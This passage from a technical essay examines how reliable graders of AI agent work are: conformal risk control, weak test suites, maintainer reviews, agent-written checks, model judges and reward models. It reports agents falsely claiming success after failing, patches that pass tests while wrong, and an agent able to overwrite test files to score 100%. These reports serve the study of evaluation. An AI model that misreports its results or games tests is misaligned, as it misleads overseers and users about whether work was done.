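Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator, 1 − f − r, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, where the grader did little better than guessing. The grader can also change. When Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 through a hosted service, it wrongly flagged 7% of genuine citations in May 2026 and 15% in September.

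A single value of f also hides differences between tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a model judge was more lenient on easy coding issues. Estimating its error rates separately for each issue roughly halved the error in forecasts of the system's success, from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

These differences can cancel out most of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 200 wrong outputs contain arithmetic errors, which the grader passes 1% of the time, and the other 100 rest on customers' false stories, which it passes 19% of the time. On average f is 10%, and 20 wrong refunds get through. If the agent stops making arithmetic errors, it makes half as many mistakes, but 19 wrong refunds still get through and f rises to 19%. Training the agent on the grader's verdicts could produce a similar shift.

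### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for machine-learning models in general. To limit false accepts, a developer collects n wrong outputs, has the grader score them, and counts how many would pass at each possible cut-off. If k is that number and ε the limit, the method picks the lowest cut-off for which

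(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1 in the numerator is there in case the next wrong output passes. With 300 wrong outputs and a limit of 1%, the cut-off can let two through. With fewer than 99 wrong outputs, no cut-off satisfies a 1% limit, so the gate has to block everything.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so the cut-off from one particular set can still leave the false accept rate, f, above the limit. In the example with 300 wrong outputs and a 1% limit, the chance of this is 42%, assuming no two outputs have the same score. A stricter version of the method keeps f below the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. At that confidence, the cut-off in the example must reject all 300 wrong outputs.

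Both versions assume that the calibration cases and future cases come from the same mix. A shift in customers' requests or a retrained agent can break this assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the bound gets weaker as new cases differ more from the calibration cases.

The method also requires that making the gate stricter never increases the error being controlled. The false accept rate meets this condition, because raising the cut-off can't let more wrong outputs through. The share of released work that is wrong may rise, however, since a higher cut-off can remove more correct work than wrong work. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for such cases, limiting how far the error can exceed its target.

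*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used conformal risk control to stop language models partway through a bad answer. A separate grader scores the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a cut-off. An earlier method, *E-valuator* (2025), uses the whole history of scores instead.

In their main experiments, Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms, called false rejects here. They tested the monitor on mathematics problems that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the time and Mistral-7B-Instruct 26% of the time. False alarms stayed within the limit. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that with a 20% limit on false alarms, the monitor caught about 75% of Haiku's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's, nearly the same shares as E-valuator did.

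With these figures, the formula for accepted work gives an error rate of about 3% for the Haiku solutions that get through and about 42% for the Mistral solutions, if the monitor raises false alarms on 20% of correct solutions. The monitor meets the same limit in both cases, but Mistral makes far more mistakes.

A limit on false alarms also doesn't control how many bad outputs the monitor misses. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the monitor caught only 32% of the harmful ones at the same 20% limit, compared with 54% for E-valuator. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the underlying score, since a monitor "can only be as good as its verifier signal". Their method can limit missed detections instead, as a safety gate needs to, but this raises false alarms.

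Even a valid guarantee may cover the wrong quantity. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a system that handles some security alerts automatically and leaves the rest to people. At one setting, all the errors counted under the conformal guarantee were on alerts left to people, and none of the automated decisions were wrong. The paper therefore advises operators to report the rate of wrong automated decisions directly.

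## How reliable tests and other executable checks are

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, but the program may have to handle many others. Passing the suite therefore shows only that the program gives the expected results on the tested inputs.

A patch is a proposed change to a program's code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, call a patch plausible if it passes a given test suite, and correct only if the program then does what it should in every situation it is meant to handle.

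### A patch that passes and is wrong

One patch examined in *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two can differ. The task, django-11276, comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's escape() function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes, so that a browser displays them instead of treating them as instructions. The task was to change the format of those codes.

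Another Django function, urlize(), turns web addresses in text into links. It receives text that escape() has already processed, so it must convert escape()'s codes back into ordinary characters before handling an address. The developers' fix updated both functions, but the coding agent Trae updated only escape(), which left urlize() checking for the old codes.

The benchmark's test ran escape() and compared the output with the new format. Trae's patch passed because escape() was now correct. The patch failed a test by Li and colleagues that sent text through both functions and checked the final link. The mistake was in code that Trae hadn't changed, so a reviewer who looked only at the changed lines could easily have missed it too.

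### How automated program repair learned this

Researchers ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. Early repair systems such as GenProg generated many small changes to a faulty program and accepted one that passed all the tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for three of these systems. Most of the patches did not give correct outputs even on the test inputs, but errors in the testing software let them pass. According to Wu and colleagues, one set-up repaired the PHP interpreter and used the patched interpreter to help check its own test results.

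Most of the patches that did pass were also wrong, and amounted to deleting a feature. Deleting code that causes a crash stops the crash, and the tests pass as long as none of them uses the deleted feature. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many passing patches as the earlier systems, and a larger number of correct ones.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, described the problem as overfitting, where a patch satisfies the tests used to create it but not the underlying requirement. They judged patches with tests that the repair tools had not used. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

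In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) gave two patch generation systems up to 12 hours to explore the possible patches for each bug. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. That ratio doesn't apply to today's agents, which start from a much better guess, but they also revise their code until the tests pass.

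### How many passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench, takes its issues from Python projects and its tests from the developers' pull requests. The developers wrote each test to confirm one fix and had no reason to think about all the ways an AI agent might get that fix wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the benchmark's top 30 agents and used GPT-5 to write stricter tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the fix affected but the existing tests never ran. It then made subtly wrong versions of the correct patch, and whenever one of these passed, it wrote a new test to catch it. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%). The first-place agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth.

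That 19.8% is the share of accepted work that was wrong. The original tests' false accept rate, the share of wrong attempts they passed, is higher. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which about 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong and the new rejections were justified, 6,143 attempts were wrong in total, and the original tests passed 36% of them.

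Yu and colleagues studied 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the rest to smaller errors such as mishandled edge cases. In one task, Django's administration page had to show a "Save as new" button to anyone with permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change existing records. The original tests did not include a user who could add records but not change them.

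Some rejections are more debatable. In another Django task, the stricter tests supplied a database password as a number instead of text, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it. The developers' fix did convert it, but a reasonable programmer might assume that passwords are text.

Li and colleagues got a lower figure, 8.5%. Their stricter tests rejected 329 of the top ten agents' roughly 3,850 passing patches. They checked 66 of the rejected patches by hand and found the rejections justified, with one ambiguous case. Their method added tests to only 211 of the 500 tasks, so it probably missed many errors. I would treat 8.5% as a low estimate and 19.8% as a high one.

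The weaknesses behind these errors are common. Li and colleagues made small harmful changes to the correct patches and found that, for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version still passed the original tests. A language model screened out harmless alterations but may have missed some. In a sample of 77 of these tasks, the tests most often tried too few inputs (43 tasks). In 15 tasks, the tests skipped part of the code that the patch had changed. In 13, they ran the right code but checked too little of the result, and in 6, they ran in an unrealistically clean environment.

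### What project maintainers rejected

Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, expect more than passing tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code.

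Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

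The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. A working patch in poor style is not a false accept, since the tests were only meant to check whether the code works. The 24-point gap includes rejections for style, so it overstates how much broken code the tests let through.

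The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. The SWE-ABS result is therefore more relevant to a team that wants to keep broken code out, while METR's is more useful for estimating how much work will remain for reviewers.

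METR's study has several other limits. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

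### Faults in the checks themselves

A check can also be wrong about what the task requires. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had coding agents investigate the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

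Most of the faults caused correct work to fail. Some tests required details of the code that the instructions never mentioned, or enforced requirements that nobody could reasonably have guessed. Some instructions suggested the wrong behaviour. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests much more often than OpenAI did. Their method, SWE-ABS, rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests in 97 of the 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks they tried. The two results are compatible because OpenAI was looking for tasks too flawed to use, whereas SWE-ABS counts any task where at least one such patch fails its stricter tests.

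Database checks can also miss failures. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by a real agent based on GPT-4o. It would pass only 6% of the retail tasks, because fewer of them require the database to stay unchanged. The retailer's gate could make the same mistake when a customer isn't owed a refund, because the database looks the same whether the agent refused politely or crashed before reading her message. A better check would also confirm that the agent looked up the order and sent a reply.

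The same paper found other faults that could easily occur in deployed checks:

- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random numbers, but always arranged in the same shapes and memory layouts. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped working properly because the websites had changed. One agent's score on these tasks came out 28 points too low.
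- In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes, and so score 100% without doing any of the work.

### Stricter tests reject more correct work

Adding tests to strengthen a weak set can also cause it to reject correct solutions that the test writers didn't foresee. Yu and colleagues inspected their stricter tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) required details of the developers' own solution. They corrected these tests before reporting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejections to 1,683.

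One of the faulty tests concerned pytest, a tool for running tests. Pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary values, and the developers fixed this with a function that displays them safely. They also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, although the issue didn't require this and the function's normal limit is 240. The stricter test required 42 characters or fewer, so a working fix that used the normal limit would have failed it.

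Li and colleagues screened their tests for this problem automatically. They rewrote the correct patch without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or reordering independent lines, and discarded any test that then failed. They also used a language model to look for tests tied to one solution. Together these steps removed 302 of 1,316 candidate tests, or 23%.

The original SWE-bench Verified tests seem to reject correct work less often, partly because people had already screened them for this problem. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. Because the sample is small, the true rate could still be as high as about 16%.

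Both methods for strengthening tests need a patch that is known to be correct. SWE-ABS uses it to write the tests, and both methods use it to confirm that the new tests accept correct work. A deployed grader normally has no such patch, so somebody has to write the check from the request alone.

### When an agent has to write the check

AI agents increasingly write these checks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write them with only what the agent doing the task would have. For each of 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks, an agent received the instructions and access to the environment, and had to write a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution. The program had to judge tool calls in 95 tasks, the task-solving agent's interactions or the resulting state of a system such as a database in 80, and a code patch in 47.

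Yin and colleagues then ran each program on hidden cases, 4,993 in all. Of these, 1,566 were valid solutions, many of which differed from the reference solution in presentation or method. The other 3,427 were invalid, and 798 of them were deliberate attempts to fool the check, for example by faking a sign of success.

They started with 267 tasks but first had to discard 45 because the original benchmarks' checks were faulty. The discarded tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were dropped because the software counted skipped tests as passes. In another Terminal-Bench task, the check treated a browser's failure to start as evidence that a web page was safe. Three SWE-bench tasks had faults that could give full credit when no test results came back. These checks failed open, as do some of the deployed gates described earlier.

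All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. The table shows the results of applying some of these rates to the retailer's 1,000 refund requests, 200 of which the agent gets wrong. Every missing verdict counts as a mistake.

| Model that wrote the checks | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected | Correct refunds blocked, out of 800 | Wrong refunds released, out of 200 |
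|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 261 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 258 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 238 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 348 | 7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 631 | 21 |

With GPT-6 Astra's checks, about 2% of the released refunds would be wrong, compared with 20% if the retailer released everything. But the gate would block about a third of the correct refunds. The actual results could be worse, because refund handling resembles the tasks that depend on interactions or a final state. On those tasks, the models' checks accepted only 28% of valid solutions on average, compared with 79% for tool calls and 40% for code.

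The software around the model also affects how reliable its checks are. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Claude Code than in the common set-up that Yin and colleagues used for the main comparison. In Claude Code, its checks accepted 75.8% of valid work and rejected 90.4% of invalid work. OpenAI's models all did worse in Codex than in the common set-up.

### Checks that reject everything

In the records of nine models, checks that failed every solution, valid or not, accounted for 88% to 96% of the valid solutions that a check explicitly failed. Such a check is useless, but it gets a perfect score for rejecting invalid work on its task, so it inflates the average rejection rate for invalid work.

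In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checks rejected everything. The others, on average, accepted more than 90% of valid solutions and rejected about 90% of invalid ones. So an agent-written check tends either to work fairly well or to reject everything.

When a gate runs a check on a single refund request and the result is "fail", the refund could be wrong or the check could be broken, and it is hard to tell which from that one result.

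The agents could test their own checks before submitting them, but this often didn't help. In one task, a bank's agent had to submit a credit card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that allowed only certain tools, and its list left out a harmless query that looks up past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the check rejected them. Astra's own trial solution didn't use the query, so it couldn't have exposed the mistake. The trial also failed because Astra had used up its 20 allowed runs in the environment. Astra acknowledged that it had never seen a valid solution pass, but submitted the check anyway.

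Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checks written by GPT-6 Astra to conditions that the tasks didn't impose. For eight of them, the agent had tested only solutions that met its mistaken condition. For instance, one check for a Django fix allowed changes only in certain files, and the agent's trial solution changed one of those files. For the other eight, no valid solution had fully passed the check. Yin and colleagues picked these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

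More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the agent applied the same misunderstanding to both the check and the trial solutions. More invalid examples wouldn't have helped either, because a check with a false condition may reject a bad solution for the wrong reason, which makes the check appear to work. Setting GPT-6 Astra to think harder made little difference to its overall scores, and the model used up its allowed runs much more often.

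### Agent-written tests on real patches

Yin and colleagues constructed their test cases, so real mistakes might be easier or harder to catch. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used patches that coding agents had produced. They had 12 combinations of model and agent software write tests for 619 coding tasks, then ran these tests on 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones.

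GPT-5.6 Sol's tests showed a similar imbalance, rejecting 88.6% of incorrect patches but accepting only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks, and no other combination did better. This standard is demanding because each task had more than 130 patches on average.

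Tests that pass on one known solution may still give wrong results on others. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference patch in 59.3% of tasks. In one of these tasks, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject for getting the order wrong. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentioned neither the order of the addresses nor an error for an empty list.

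This example also shows a limit of the study. Lu and colleagues screened out tasks whose official tests looked weak or too narrow, then counted a patch as correct if it passed the remaining tasks' official tests. Some of the disagreements they counted as errors may therefore be cases where the request was vague and both tests were defensible.

Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent trace every condition in its check to something in the task, then try the check on solutions that vary whatever the task leaves open. They also suggest that it keep some of its allowance for testing the final version and treat a run that couldn't finish as unresolved. They haven't tested whether this works. The retailer can similarly test a check it plans to reuse on past refunds that employees have confirmed, including some that the agent handled in unusual ways. A check written for a single new request has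 no such history, so if it fails the agent's work, an employee may have to review both the check and the work.

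## How reliable model judges and reward models are, and which errors they share with the agent

The retailer needs a model judge or a reward model to grade the parts of the refund work that code can't check. Both can grade almost any text. But developers usually build them from the same kind of language model as the agent, so they can make the same mistakes as the agent.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

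The developer gives the judge a prompt containing the request, a record of the agent's work and instructions, often a rubric. Developers usually ask for reasoning first, then a verdict in a fixed format, such as "pass" or "fail" with a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then extracts the verdict from the text. If the code can't find one, the developer has to decide how to treat the missing verdict. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a fail, so its judge fails closed.

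A model judge's verdict is a prediction based on the text in the prompt, and it can change from one run to the next. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three judges graded the same code patches twice, and each gave the same verdict both times for about 90% of the patches.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that receive the whole record of a long run in one prompt with judges that use tools to open the screenshots they select. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct runs accepted and the share of wrong runs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 69% to 81% but lowered the score of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open-weight model, from 78% to 70%.

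A model judge that only reads the record of a run also has to infer facts that code could look up. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge and hard-coded checks, both using the same checklist, with human verdicts on 120 computer-use runs. The hard-coded checks, which read the application's state directly, agreed with the human verdicts on 113 runs, while the model judge agreed on 95.

### How comparisons train a reward model

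A reward model is typically a language model altered to output one number instead of text. When developers train it on people's choices between two replies, they usually assume that these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two replies. If they are 1.7 and 0.4, the difference is 1.3 and the formula gives a 79% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

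The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would therefore leave the fit to the training data unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine how scores on different prompts relate.

This matters when a developer wants one pass mark for all requests. Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

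| Request | Correct reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Late parcel | 0.2 | −1.1 |

The model scores the correct reply 1.3 higher than the wrong one in both pairs. But any pass mark low enough to pass the correct reply about the parcel also passes the wrong reply about the kettle. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

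In practice, one network produces all the scores, so scores for similar prompts may be roughly comparable, but training on comparisons doesn't guarantee this. The reply that wins a comparison can also be incorrect, since both replies may be wrong.

A gate therefore needs a separate calibration step. The retailer can score past cases whose correct outcome it knows, then fit a curve such as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

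with its own values of a and b for each type of request. It can then set the pass mark on the probability. Alternatively, it can score a standard reply to each request, such as a polite refusal, and base the pass mark on how far the agent's reply scores above it. Any constant added to all the scores for that request then cancels out. Both methods need redoing when the developer retrains the reward model.

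Benchmarks for reward models mostly test how well they rank replies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested general-purpose models on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better reply 91% to 93% of the time. Three Gemini models averaged 87%, and five small open-weight models averaged 66%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safe and helpful replies, the first three models averaged 71%, while the Gemini and open-weight groups each averaged 65%. A high score on one set of preferences may therefore not carry over to another.

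*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) extends this kind of test from single replies to whole agent runs of up to 64 turns, but it still measures how often the reward model prefers the better of two runs. A reward model like the one in the table could get every such pair right and still have no usable pass mark.

### Agents that wrongly report success

Advani tested whether judges notice when an agent reports success after failing. The larger of the two datasets has 9,876 published runs on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which agents from eight model families handled simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. According to the benchmark's own check of the final state, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

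Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message claimed completion, with words such as "successfully" or "all set", and didn't admit failure. It counted as an honest failure if the agent said it couldn't do the task or transferred the customer to a person. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

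False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the state of the phone service. This check may not explain the lower share, since only one domain had it. The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. An AppWorld agent can end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could label these runs without interpreting prose. Of the 1,879 failed runs that ended this way, the agent claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%). These agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success".

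Five judges graded a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs under five prompts. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent didn't have.

Advani attributes the failure to confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has probably failed. Removing the closing message also helped only a little, raising Sonnet from 0.58 to 0.64 and leaving the other judges close to guessing. A small test provides more direct evidence. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style,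 about 20% to 25% of verdicts flipped.

On AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54 at separating false successes from honest failures. All 200 runs in that test had failed, and half were honest failures, so a judge that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would have scored 0.5. The result shows that judges didn't rate false successes as worse than honest failures, but it doesn't show that they passed the false successes.

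### Simple detectors trained on past runs

Advani also trained simple detectors. One counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. This kind of detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks unseen in training, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, a detector that read only the sequence of app calls reached 0.95. But the tau2-bench figure is the relevant one for a gate, because the AppWorld detector too was separating false successes from honest failures, which the status that the agent writes to the database already does.

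One of the study's headline comparisons overstates the detectors' advantage. If a person reviews the 10% of runs with the most suspicious scores, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs used to test the detector were false successes, compared with nearly half of those used to test the judge. With that many, even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it's a fairer comparison, and the detector's is still clearly higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

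The detector transfers poorly because it learns the wording of a particular agent in a particular business. Detectors trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70 on average. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind raised a detector's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Even in its own domain, half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. Advani recommends using such detectors to decide which runs people should review, and checking the final state directly where the stakes are higher.

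### Newer judges

The judges in Advani's study date from 2024 and 2025. Li tested four newer ones on 1,240 τ-bench conversations. Li gave the judges the store's policy, the conversation and the tool results, and asked them whether the agent had succeeded, including whether it had followed the policy. Li then compared their verdicts with the benchmark's own check of the final database.

GPT-6 Sol passed 7% of the failed conversations but rejected 79% of the successful ones. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the failures and rejected 19% of the successes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best balance, misjudging about a quarter of each kind, while Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged 34% to 42% of each.

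If 200 of the retailer's 1,000 decisions were wrong, a grader with GPT-6 Sol's rates would release 14 wrong refunds and only 168 correct ones, leaving 632 customers waiting for correct refunds. A grader with GPT-5 mini's rates would release 114 wrong refunds and 648 correct ones. About 15% of the refunds it released would be wrong, compared with 20% without a grader.

GPT-6 Sol made some of its rejections because it applied a stricter standard than the benchmark. Under the τ-bench policy, agents must not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, but the benchmark's reward doesn't take this rule into account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two agents, broke the rule in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful work and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. As a result, GPT-6 Sol ranked GPT-4o well ahead on the retail tasks,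 although Claude had completed more of them.

Li also gave judges patches from 35 coding agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failing patches, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66%. The judges saw only the issue and the patch and couldn't run anything, so a reviewer with access to the code should do better. The tests used to label patches as passing or failing also have faults. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of failing patches that most judges had accepted, it disputed the test result for 23% of them. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the judges' average false accept rates by only about two to four percentage points.

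The same judges accepted failing patches more often from stronger agents. When Li compared agents on the same issues, false accept rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the more capable half of the agents. This is a correlation, but it gives the retailer another reason to measure its grader again after upgrading its agent.

Li's results on closing messages differ from Advani's. In a randomized test with 21 agents, Li added the agent's final message to the patch. The false accept rate changed by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the judge, which is consistent with no effect. A patch contains the work itself, so the agent's description of it may matter less than in a customer-service conversation.

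Long computer-use runs are also hard to judge because the final steps can look correct despite an earlier mistake. In one recording from Lù and colleagues, the instructions call for a logo with a triangle. Partway through the 115-step run, the person recording it draws a pentagon instead, then colours and exports it as instructed. A judge will notice the mistake only if it checks the shape.

The team made the wrong runs by having people record two closely related tasks, then swapping the instructions. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 accepted 10% of wrong runs and rejected 28% of correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 25% and rejected 23%. The team chose these items because three other models often misjudged them, so error rates on ordinary work should be lower. On the easier items, both judges had a balanced accuracy above 92%.

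A judge's reliability also depends on its design. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that its Universal Verifier had a false accept rate of 1% to 8% when measured against human labels, compared with more than 30% for earlier judges.

Newer agents still make false claims of success that judges need to catch. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control robots by writing code and then report whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34%, or 27% when it ran in Claude Code. The samples are small, with 20 failed attempts for Astra and about 40 for each Claude setup.

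### Over-crediting and a possible remedy

Quinn and colleagues use "over-crediting" to mean a judge's tendency to pass failed runs that read well. In one of their examples, an airline agent tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up". The agent told the customer the booking had succeeded, and a judge with a generic rubric passed the run with high confidence.

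They address this by building the rubric from labelled runs. A model first uses the generic rubric to grade a batch of runs whose true outcomes are known. It then receives the runs it misgraded, with the correct labels, and rewrites the rubric to describe evidence that would have led to the right verdict. The process repeats, and the version that does best on a separate set of runs becomes the final rubric. For τ-bench, this produced five criteria, covering authentication, verifying the order, fulfilling the request, avoiding tool errors and communicating clearly.

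On 52 failed test runs, the generic rubric wrongly passed nine and the new one six. The new rubric corrected three errors, including the flight booking, and added none. That is a third less over-crediting, though the paper describes it as roughly half, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, false accepts fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failed runs.

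The judge was also too weak to use as a gate. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both judge and agent. With either rubric, it passed only two of the ten successful runs, so six of the eight runs that the improved judge passed were failures. The study's method for writing a rubric is sensible, but it would take a stronger judge to show how much the method helps. Putting labelled examples in the prompt made the results worse. With four examples, the judge passed 17 of the 52 failures.

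A more basic instruction, to check each step, may also help. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs from a simulated support desk. Some of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw every step but was asked only about the reply flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the clean runs they came from. Telling it to check each step raised the difference to 100 points, meaning it flagged every faulty run and no clean ones, though the task was simple and scripted.

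When Mohammadi showed the judge only the request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. It couldn't have detected the faults, because its input was identical to that of the clean runs, which it was flagging at the same rate. A retailer that tests its grader on planted errors should therefore also run it on the original, correct cases.

### What a fresh context removes

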